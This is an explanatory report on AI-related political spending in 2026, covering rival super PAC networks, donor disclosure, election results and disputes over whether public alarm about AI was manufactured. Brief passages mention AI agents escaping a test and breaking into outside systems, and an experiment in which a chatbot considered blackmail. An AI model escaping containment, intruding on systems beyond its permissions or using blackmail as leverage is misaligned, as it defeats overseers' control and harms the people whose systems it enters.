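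These totals cover the large companies' lobbying on every subject, not only AI, and they leave out most of the money on the safety side. Grants to think tanks, fellows' salaries and research papers do not count as lobbying, so the filings do not include Open Philanthropy's $97 million for CSET. They also leave out state lobbying. Encode and the Secure AI Project hired lobbyists in Nebraska within days of each other, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left*, and the Secure AI Project does not publish its donors.

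A fair comparison that counts grants for AI safety work must also count the companies' own research grants, advertising and gifts to think tanks. Lobbying filings leave out all of these. Counting grants only on the advocates' side can make them appear to outspend the industry. The $168 million that Coefficient Giving put into AI safety work in 2024 is about 13 times what Google spends on federal lobbying in a year.

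### The election networks

Leading the Future, the largest industry network, launched in August 2025 with $100 million in backing, according to Fortune (2025). It wants light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws. It followed the model of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC. Fairshake spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to punish its critics and reward friends in both parties, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million, by Gage's account, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million. Curi reports in *AI safety money floods into political races* (2026) that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of the same size, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI.

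Public First formed a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Its donors include Anthropic, which has given $40 million to the network's nonprofit, and Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. Guardrails Alliance draws support from technology workers and two unions of teachers and professors, and had raised $11.7 million by October. Its executive director, Shaunna Thomas, says the Republican leadership is out of step with most Americans on AI, but the group has also opposed some Democrats. Guardrails Alliance belongs to the AI populists, as does Tomorrow Together, a super PAC led by a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign.

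Leading the Future and Public First each run one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans, so one network's advertisements can contradict each other. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes an advertisement by Leading the Future's Democratic arm that praised a Utah candidate because he "fought back against MAGA". The network also supported Chris Gober, a Texas Republican whom another advertisement called a "MAGA warrior". Voters who responded to either message were not endorsing a policy on AI.

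### From a nonprofit to a super PAC

A super PAC must name its donors in filings with the Federal Election Commission, but a 501(c)(4) nonprofit usually does not have to. A donor who wants to stay anonymous can give to the nonprofit, which then gives to the super PAC. The super PAC reports the nonprofit as its donor, and the original donor's name does not appear in the filing.

Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* worked out from early filings that at least $5.5 million had reached Public First's super PACs in this way. Anthropic had given the nonprofit $20 million by then, but on condition that none of it be used to influence federal elections. The $5.5 million must therefore have come from other donors, whom Public First would not name. The arrangement is legal and common, but awkward for a network that campaigns for more openness from AI companies.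 The criticism carries more weight because Transformer's publisher has taken money from Open Philanthropy.

Anthropic's gift can increase what the network spends on candidates even if everyone keeps to the company's condition. If the gift pays for polling, staff and advertisements about AI policy, Public First can keep its other donations for elections.

Leading the Future names its donors, which makes it the more transparent of the two at this stage. But it also funds Build American AI, a nonprofit that does not disclose its donors. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites the Intercept's finding that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog says this broke the disclosure rules.

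### Is Public First an industry group?

Anthropic, Public First's largest known donor, has a commercial interest in how Congress regulates AI. Molly White, a researcher who tracks technology money in politics, told Michigan Public that the fight between Public First and Leading the Future "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic" (*An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026). Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, doubts that Leading the Future would exist if Anthropic had not been promoting state AI laws.

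The other answer is that much of Public First's money came from donors other than Anthropic. Its nonprofit said it had raised $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and Anthropic had given a quarter of that. Anthropic's second $20 million brings its share to at most about 40%, if Public First's total is right. Brad Carson, who leads the network, says employees of OpenAI and Google have also given. The largest individual donor named in the early filings, Michael Cohen, is an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who wanted to counter the industry's political spending. Many of these people would want binding rules on frontier models even if Anthropic did not exist.

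Public First's choice of candidates also slightly favours this second answer. It backed Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, who had both written bills that Anthropic wanted changed. But Anthropic later supported the RAISE Act and SB 53, so neither candidate was an opponent of the company. A dispute like the one over Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Encode attacked, would be a better test. If Public First funded a legislator who was trying to make such a bill stricter against Anthropic's wishes, it would be hard to call the group Anthropic's instrument. Naming its other donors would also help show its independence. Until it does one of these things, Public First is most accurately described as an advocacy group with a dominant corporate donor.

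### New York's 12th district

The two networks opposed each other directly in the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan on 23 June 2026. Leading the Future chose Bores, the RAISE Act's main author, as its first big target. In an early advertisement, it warned that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", according to WYSU (2026).

*Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that super PACs favouring AI safety rules spent about $19 million supporting Bores, and that Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Other articles give lower totals because they count fewer groups. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* puts Public First's own spending at roughly $13 million, which leaves about $6 million for allies such as Dream NYC, whose donors include Anthropic and OpenAI staff. Sledge's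 total of $21.3 million covers only Public First and Leading the Future.

Bores lost to another state legislator, Micah Lasher, who won with 39% of the vote. Spending on the two sides was almost level, with $19 million for Bores and $18 million against him or for Lasher. The $18 million includes $10 million spent on Lasher by a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. Excluding that money, Bores's side spent more than twice as much as the other. Lasher was the favourite and had the support of Governor Hochul and of Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman.

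Democrats also could not use the primary to vote against AI regulation, because Lasher, the winner, had much the same policy as the legislator Leading the Future disliked and kept out. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* notes that Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and wanted a moratorium on new data centres. In his victory speech he told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either.

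Encode's Nathan Calvin says Bores was polling in single digits before the attacks began, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Bores also said the spending had drawn attention to AI. Both have reasons to give this account. Bores had $19 million of help, which would raise most candidates' poll numbers even without a backlash.

### The general election

Most accounts of AI election money rely on a tracker run by Transformer. By 6 November it had recorded $27.9 million of super PAC spending on the industry side and $44.4 million on the side Transformer labels "pro-safety", which includes the two populist groups.

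The Manhattan primary in which Bores ran accounts for much of the difference. In late June the tracker showed $22 million for the industry side and nearly $28 million for its opponents. Without that race, the totals would have been about $14 million for the industry side and $9 million for its opponents. The balance changed over the summer and autumn, when the industry side added only about $6 million and its opponents added about $16 million. Sledge thinks Leading the Future held back because it had noticed how much the public disliked AI.

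The tracker also leaves out a good deal of money. Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, according to a CNBC article reposted by Rep. Lieu's office, and it finished the election with just over $20 million. Its spending on races does not explain the difference. Some of the $125 million may have been pledges that never arrived, and some went to the nonprofit and to other costs that do not count as spending on a candidate. Public First's $80 million also exceeds what its super PACs spent. The safety and populist groups' reported campaign spending was higher than the industry's, but nobody outside the networks can say which side spent more on politics as a whole.

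The table shows the results Gage lists for each network's notable races. The two populist groups mostly spent against candidates, so for them success means the candidate lost.

| Network | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Jared Moskowitz (D, Florida) | Darline Graham (R, South Carolina), Aaron Flint (R, Montana), Laurie Buckhout (R, North Carolina) |
| Public First | Manny Rutinel (D, Colorado), Brian Poindexter (D, Ohio), Bob Brooks (D, Pennsylvania), Scott Wiener (D, California), Pete Ricketts (R, Nebraska) | Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer (R, Texas), Rhett Marques (R, Alabama), Scott Singer (R, Florida) |
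| Guardrails Alliance | Against Jon Husted (R, Ohio), Flint, Jay Feely (R, Arizona), Buckhout, Jimmy Gomez (D, California) | None |
| Tomorrow Together | Against Husted, Roger Marshall (R, Kansas), Juan Ciscomani (R, Arizona), Tom Barrett (R, Michigan), Derrick Van Orden (R, Wisconsin), Rob Bresnahan (R, Pennsylvania) | None |

Leading the Future spent more on Graham, a Senate candidate, than on anyone else in the general election. Estimates of the amount range from $3.2 million in federal filings to $4.8 million in press reports. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". In Florida, Moskowitz, whom Leading the Future supported, beat the Republican, Singer, who had the support of Public First, the network that wanted stricter rules. The populists' record of eleven defeats in eleven attempts counts Husted twice.

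Some of these results came in races where groups had spent money months earlier. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that Public First supported Marques and Ricketts in their primaries. Marques won his primary with $960,000 of help but lost in November, so the spending on him could be counted as a win, a loss or one of each.

### Why the published totals differ

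| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $48 million | Safety groups, individual donors and Guardrails Alliance, by mid-October (Curi) |
| $50.7 million | Leading the Future and Public First, in primaries only (Sledge) |
| $72.3 million | AI super PACs on both sides, by 6 November (Gage, from Transformer's tracker) |
| $79 million | AI super PACs on both sides, in 68 House and Senate races (White's tracker) |
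| $250 million | AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together (White) |

The first figure covers one side of the dispute and includes gifts from researchers, so it is not comparable with a total for both sides. The $250 million is mostly cryptocurrency money. White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) puts crypto's share at $170 million, which leaves about $80 million for AI, consistent with White's own tracker. The gap between $72 million and $79 million is probably because the two trackers include different groups.

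### What the results say about money

A candidate's party predicted the results much better than the source of the money did. Guessing that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose gives the right result for 19 of the 21 candidates in the table. The exceptions are Ricketts and Gomez. Gomez's defeat is the best evidence of Guardrails Alliance's influence, because a national swing to the Democrats cannot explain why a Democrat lost, though local reasons might.

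In that swing, at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House seats had changed hands by the morning after, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen 2026), and later counts put the House figure above 40. *Takeaways from the 2026 midterm elections* (Zimmermann 2026) attributes the result to the Iran war and rising costs. Big donors with no interest in AI policy lost too. *'This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'* (Gioino 2026) mentions two billionaires who lost their own races.

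Many of the networks' victories were in seats their candidates could hardly lose, so they don't show that the networks can decide close races. White calls this a "back the winners" strategy, which earns a politician's gratitude and improves a group's record at little cost. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Five days before the vote, Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

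Anger over data centres was a separate influence on the elections. Voters sided against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a count of more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races in which Democrats ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. People who object to a data centre because of their electricity bill may not care about extinction, and they had reason to vote against "Data Center Darline" even without Public First.

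How much AI appeared to matter to voters depended on the poll question. In an NBC exit poll that let people choose as many factors as they liked, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*, cite a New York Times/Siena poll that allowed only one answer, in which fewer than 0.5% named either as the most important issue. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, point out that more people cited corruption, the cost of living and the war than AI. They write for the Center for AI Safety, which would gain from claiming the victory, but they call AI's effect on the congressional results unclear.

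The money could influence legislators even if it changed no election result. Kovacevich thinks both networks spend partly to send politicians a message, with Leading the Future warning them not to regulate AI without the industry and Public First promising to help those who do. Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi he started giving because he feared the industry's money would silence candidates. There is little sign that it silenced them. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, attacked the AI super PACs in his campaign for the state Senate and won his June race. In October Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working. Members of Congress deciding whether to sponsor an AI bill in 2027 will remember that Bores lost, but also that the winner had co-sponsored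 Bores's AI law.

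## Whether public alarm about AI was manufactured

Legislators deciding whether to sponsor an AI bill look at opinion polls as well as election results, and the polls show that the public is worried about AI. Critics say AI safety advocates paid to create this worry and now cite it as a reason for new laws. If that is true, the advocates cannot fairly claim they are only asking for what voters already want.

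### Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. According to Roytburg (2025), Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with extinction risk. Weiss-Blatt traced more than $1 billion of their funding to a few donors, including Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, and concluded that the movement was "top down". A month before Sacks's post, another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, had attacked an "AI safety industrial complex" (Fortune, 2025).

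Sacks argued that this "propaganda money" had worked, citing a poll in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson replied that AI had "enormous potential" but also posed unprecedented risks, and that leaders across the political spectrum agreed. This reply defends the foundation's grants but doesn't answer his point about the poll.

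Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, which draws on international surveys by the polling firm Ipsos, shows that Canadians and the Dutch were about as doubtful about AI as Americans. Only 40% of Canadians and 36% of the Dutch thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks. The American share had risen by four points since 2022, while grants for AI safety were growing, though effective propaganda should have lowered it.

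The $1 billion is a poor measure of propaganda too, since it includes money for research.

### From the staff letter to the White House memo

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed that OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and broken into outside systems. A week later about 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

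On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Huamani, 2026, *'Gambling with our lives'*). More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight. By comparison, a similar post by Jan Leike on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million in two days. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon and put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10%. Senator Ted Cruz, who had spent two years fighting AI regulation, called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

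Dario Amodei then published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk also called for slower development. Trump rejected the idea. On 14 September he told Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, "The whole thing is a hoax," according to Scribner. At the Defense Department, Emil Michael, an under secretary, called the ideology of effective altruism "dangerous", and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, complained of its "sanctimonious rhetoric", Forlini reported.

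The following week, a memo by an outside political adviser to Trump circulated in the White House, according to *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). The adviser claimed that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". A passage headed "The Anthropic knot" described the Amodeis' real family tie to Open Philanthropy's former head. But the adviser also listed abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds" without directly connecting any of them to Dario Amodei. The memo was mainly an attempt to make the movement look strange to conservatives, but the movement could be strange and still be right about the dangers of AI.

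The attacks do not seem to have reduced public alarm. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and suggests that hostility to AI grew after the administration's campaign began. One poll cannot show that hostility grew, but it does show that most Americans had not accepted the claim that the risk was a hoax.

### Whether Coxon had help

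Two days after Trump's remark, Sacks suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation, according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). Money would be the simplest motive, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and frightening claims can make AI sound powerful. Coxon denied this. He had not been at Anthropic long enough for his shares to vest (Pearl, 2026, *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*), so he would not profit from a higher share price.

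Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long worked on building human-level AI, made a more careful accusation. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) argued that Coxon had feared advanced AI before he joined OpenAI or Anthropic, rather than becoming alarmed through his work as a programmer, and that an organised network helped him choose when to speak out. Goertzel thought the fear was sincere. If this is right, readers who took Coxon for a convert gave his warning too much weight. But holding a belief for a long time doesn't make it false, and Coxon had still worked inside two leading labs.

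The most specific evidence came from Pirate Wires, the site that accused Dan Hendrycks of a conflict of interest in 2024. On 24 September it reported that DEY., a public relations firm with several prominent safety advocates as clients, had been booking Coxon's interviews, although he had insisted that he was not working with any outside organisation. SmokingJoe (2026) copied the post to the forum Free Republic under the title *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*. *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (Smith, 2026) repeated the claim on the conservative site RedState. One unnamed source with "direct knowledge" told Pirate Wires that the firm had also booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares of MIRI, to coincide with Coxon's announcement.

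The claim about Soares matters most because the firm could have booked those interviews only if it knew the date beforehand. If the sources are right, Coxon's denial was misleading and the announcement was at least partly planned. But campaigners often plan announcements, and booking television interviews doesn't explain how 100 million people read a post on its first night.

Lichtenberg offers two explanations for that. By September the public was already angry about data centres, which it had not been when Leike resigned. The posts may also have set off an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who developed the idea, also described "availability entrepreneurs" who try to start cascades on purpose. Coxon's supporters may have been doing that.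 But others had failed with much the same message and better-known names, so it is hard to believe that anyone could produce such a reaction at will.

### Two investigations into coordination

On 29 October the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper that Peter Thiel co-founded in 1987, published the broadest claim of coordination. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) alleged a "premeditated effort" to use the Hugging Face incident, the staff letter and Coxon's resignation to win support for a slowdown. Wang traced the careers, donations and funders of the people and organisations involved.

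The staff letter disclosed that it had organisational support from two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode. Wang found that Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, had held an account on effective altruism's forum since 2015 and had been a director at Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's Future Fund. But Hedley worked at Longview in 2024 and 2025, after the Future Fund collapsed in 2022. Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, had given money to a super PAC supported by Public First, which Wang describes as primarily funded by Anthropic. Anthropic appears to have provided at most about 40% of that network's money.

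Wang also noted that two AI bills reached Congress two days after the incident, and said that their sponsors, Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, had accepted donations from Anthropic. American law bars companies from giving to federal candidates, so the money must have come from employees or a committee they fund. The speed is less suspicious than it looks because Obernolte had published a draft of his bill in June, and legislators often wait for an event that draws attention to a bill they have already written.

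These biographies show that the people behind the letter knew each other's world and often shared donors, but not that anyone directed the events. Suppose, as an invented example, that one donor funds 60% of the groups in a field. Two groups picked at random would both have its money 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), even if they had never spoken. If a second donor also funds 60%, independently of the first, the chance that the two groups share at least one donor rises to about 59%. Donors also tend to choose groups that already agree with them, so their grantees will often react to the same news in the same way. Showing coordination would take something like a common script, messages agreeing on a date, or a payment for a particular act. The claim about DEY. and Soares is evidence of this kind, but it rests on anonymous sources.

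A month before the Stanford Review article, Johnston (2026) made nearly the opposite accusation in Model Republic, that accounts tied to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz, Leading the Future and other industry groups had largely generated and amplified the backlash against AI safety. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and sort them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety to the "woke left". All nine became much more common after Coxon's resignation.

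Johnston's evidence is more systematic than Wang's but has similar limits. He chose the accounts because they were spreading the attacks, so his figures cannot show what share of all hostile posts came from people with ties to industry. One would also expect a sudden rise after a huge news story if thousands of people were simply annoyed by it. Johnston acknowledges that some of the busiest critics had no known industry ties and that safety groups are also well funded.

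Model Republic is partisan in this dispute. Its publisher is the Midas Project, which Johnston runs and which OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025. On the Manifund fundraising page *The Midas Project*, Johnston wrote that the group's largest institutional grant up to then was $31,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Tallinn set up that fund, which also supports Encode. By Wang's method, Johnston would be part of the network too.

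In November, Model Republic published *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, in which Philip Dowdell followed the tracking links in posts by more than 80 influencers on X to Urban Legend, a marketing company that pays per click. Dowdell found at least two dozen AI campaigns, most of which promoted articles favourable to the industry or attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke". Only three of the articles were cautious about AI. Most posts did not mention payment, but one was labelled an advertisement and named Build American AI, the nonprofit funded by Leading the Future. Tracking links are stronger evidence than shared friends because they connect a particular post to a company that pays for posts. But they do not always reveal the client, and Urban Legend declined to comment.

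### The advocates' own publicity

AI safety advocates also pay for publicity. When Anthropic doubled its gift to the Public First network in July 2026, it said the aim was to "raise the salience of this urgent policy debate", according to Axios (2026). An AI company was openly paying to draw more attention to AI policy, so this part of Sacks's charge is true.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) dates the shift towards mass persuasion to about 2025. Over the previous decade, donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions to take extinction risk seriously. Then the Future of Life Institute began funding online creators and planned to spend $100,000 a month on them. A fellowship in Berkeley asked experienced creators to spend eight weeks devoting 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. ControlAI's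 own videos drew just over 8,000 views across 2025 and early 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million.

The creators do not always believe the message. Hank Green, whose science channel made a sponsored episode with ControlAI that got 1.8 million views, said he leaned towards thinking it was "silly" to expect AI to kill everyone. Others have learned that frightening titles draw more viewers. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, made one about an experiment in which a chatbot considered blackmail, and it did poorly. He then replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, based on a detail in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached ten million views.

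Critics also accuse the movement of building a fake grassroots campaign on the right. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* reports that Oliver Zhang, a co-founder of the Center for AI Safety, helped to incorporate Humans First, a populist group that recruited a correspondent from Steve Bannon's programme and got Bannon to sign its founding document. If so, its conservative supporters deserved to know who had set it up. But Bannon had fought the AI companies since at least the moratorium of 2025, and his distrust of them did not depend on effective altruists. The Dossier is the newsletter of Jordan Schachtel, whom Dowdell identifies as a senior adviser to Innovation Council Action. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reports that this group, which has Sacks's blessing, planned to spend more than $100 million on Republicans in the midterms.

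### Donor-funded journalism

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, launched in 2022, pays early-career reporters to cover AI inside established newsrooms. The center says it also awards grants of $1,000 to $15,000 for individual stories. Time, Bloomberg, the Guardian, NBC News and the Los Angeles Times have taken its fellows. The programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025.

Tarbell names Open Philanthropy as its largest donor. The Washington Examiner reported that the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund each gave between $100,000 and $1 million. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* also lists several donors with no obvious tie to the movement, such as the economist Robert Shiller's family foundation. Transformer, the publication whose tracker supplied many of the election spending totals, is a Tarbell project and says its funding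 comes primarily from Open Philanthropy.

*AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) quotes Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, as saying that a "strict firewall" separates funders from coverage. People at three host organisations confirmed to Tani that the host newsroom assigns and edits the fellows' work. But the safeguards failed at least once. In late 2025 Tarbell's fellow at NBC News wrote about OpenAI's legal demands on its critics, including the Future of Life Institute, a Tarbell funder. NBC disclosed the connection only after OpenAI complained. No one has shown the story to be inaccurate, but readers should have been told about the funding from the start.

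The Examiner reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent subjects. It did not compare them with articles by other reporters on the same beat, who may have written about safety just as often. Its examples also fit the charge poorly, because they include stories about chatbots and eating disorders, deepfakes, cheating, bigotry and data centres' energy use. These are the present harms that AI ethics researchers accuse safety donors of neglecting. Nine days after Coxon resigned, the newspaper returned to the subject with *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), which describes the groups' backers as allies of Anthropic. In June, The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* had called Tarbell a "funding pipeline".

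As with the Horizon fellows, selection is a more serious worry than control. A newsroom that is laying people off has good reason to accept a free reporter, but Tani thought editors should "think twice". Semafor, where Tani works, had ended its own agreement with a Tarbell fellow after a few weeks. AI companies fund journalism too. The Pulitzer Center notes that Google and Meta have resumed doing so and that OpenAI has joined them. Tarbell's arrangement isn't harmless on that account, but its 16 junior reporters are too few to explain public alarm about AI across a country.

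### Polls before and after the campaigns

If donors' spending on persuasion caused the public's fear of AI, that fear should have grown as the spending grew. The Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 how they feel about the increased use of AI in daily life.

| Pew survey | More concerned than excited | Events around that time |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | Donors fund research and elite institutions |
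| December 2022 | 38% | ChatGPT is two weeks old |
| August 2023 | 52% | The pause letter and extinction statement have appeared that spring |
| August 2024 | 51% | Tarbell has seven fellows |
| June 2025 | 50% | Safety groups are starting to pay video creators |

The whole increase in public alarm came in the eight months after ChatGPT's release. Advocates may have contributed, because their two open letters got worldwide coverage, and Hoes and Gilardi's experiment showed that even five headlines about extinction can slightly raise people's belief in an AI catastrophe. But the letters cost little, and alarm had not risen further by mid-2025 despite the more expensive efforts that Sacks called propaganda.

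Fear of extinction in particular predates most of the funding for AI safety advocacy. In 2015, a year before Open Philanthropy started its AI programme, a Monmouth University poll found that 44% of Americans were worried that intelligent machines could one day threaten the human race. By January 2023, two months before the pause letter, the figure was 55%. Hollywood films had played on this fear long before any foundation took an interest in it.

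American opinion moved again in 2026, this time against data centres, and safety advocates had little to do with it. Lichtenberg cites three sets of polling data in which the shift appeared in February and March, months before the Hugging Face incident. By September 77% of Americans were worried about higher electricity prices.

Other worries about AI also move people more than the fears that donors paid to spread. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work for the safety cause, found that the public ranked extinction lowest among its worries about AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on effective altruism's forum, describes an experiment with 3,467 British adults in which extinction scored 14 out of 100 for willingness to act, the lowest of the harms tested. About 300 people came to PauseAI's largest protest up to that point, in London in February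 2026, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town got more than 1,800 signatures. These findings are credible partly because they were bad news for the people who published them. They are also compatible with the Politico poll, since someone can think AI might destroy humanity and still care more about their electricity bill.

The advocates do not control the wider anger either. After somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in the spring of 2026, OpenAI's Chris Lehane blamed the rhetoric of "doomers", and an account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about a book by MIRI's leaders. But PauseAI condemned the attack, and the people who celebrated it came mostly from outside the movement, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

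### Experts, politicians and the public

Donors spent their first decade on elites, but the public was more worried about AI than experts were when Pew asked the public and about 1,000 American AI experts the same questions in 2024. Among the public, 51% were more concerned than excited, compared with 15% of the experts. Only 17% of the public expected AI to be good for the country over the next 20 years, compared with 56% of the experts. Similar shares of both groups, 58% of the public and 56% of the experts, worried more that the government would do too little to regulate AI than that it would go too far. Pew's experts were mostly people who had spoken at AI conferences, so the survey does not show what legislators or their aides thought.

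In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute asked people in late 2022 what would make them more comfortable with AI, and 62% chose laws and regulation. Two years later, 72% did. A YouGov poll in January 2025 found that 87% would support a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, and 60% would ban AI smarter than humans. The exact numbers deserve little weight, because ControlAI paid for that poll and few people will tell a pollster that they oppose proof of safety. But even a much smaller majority would far exceed the share of Parliament that had signed ControlAI's statement by May 2026, which was about one member in fifteen.

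This gap makes it difficult to argue that advocates have secured more safety than the public wants, which is what capture by a cause group would mean under Carpenter and Moss's definition. But the polls don't show how much people would give up for that safety. Hardly any of these questions mentioned a tradeoff, such as slower medical research or losing access to the newest American models, and support would probably fall if they did.
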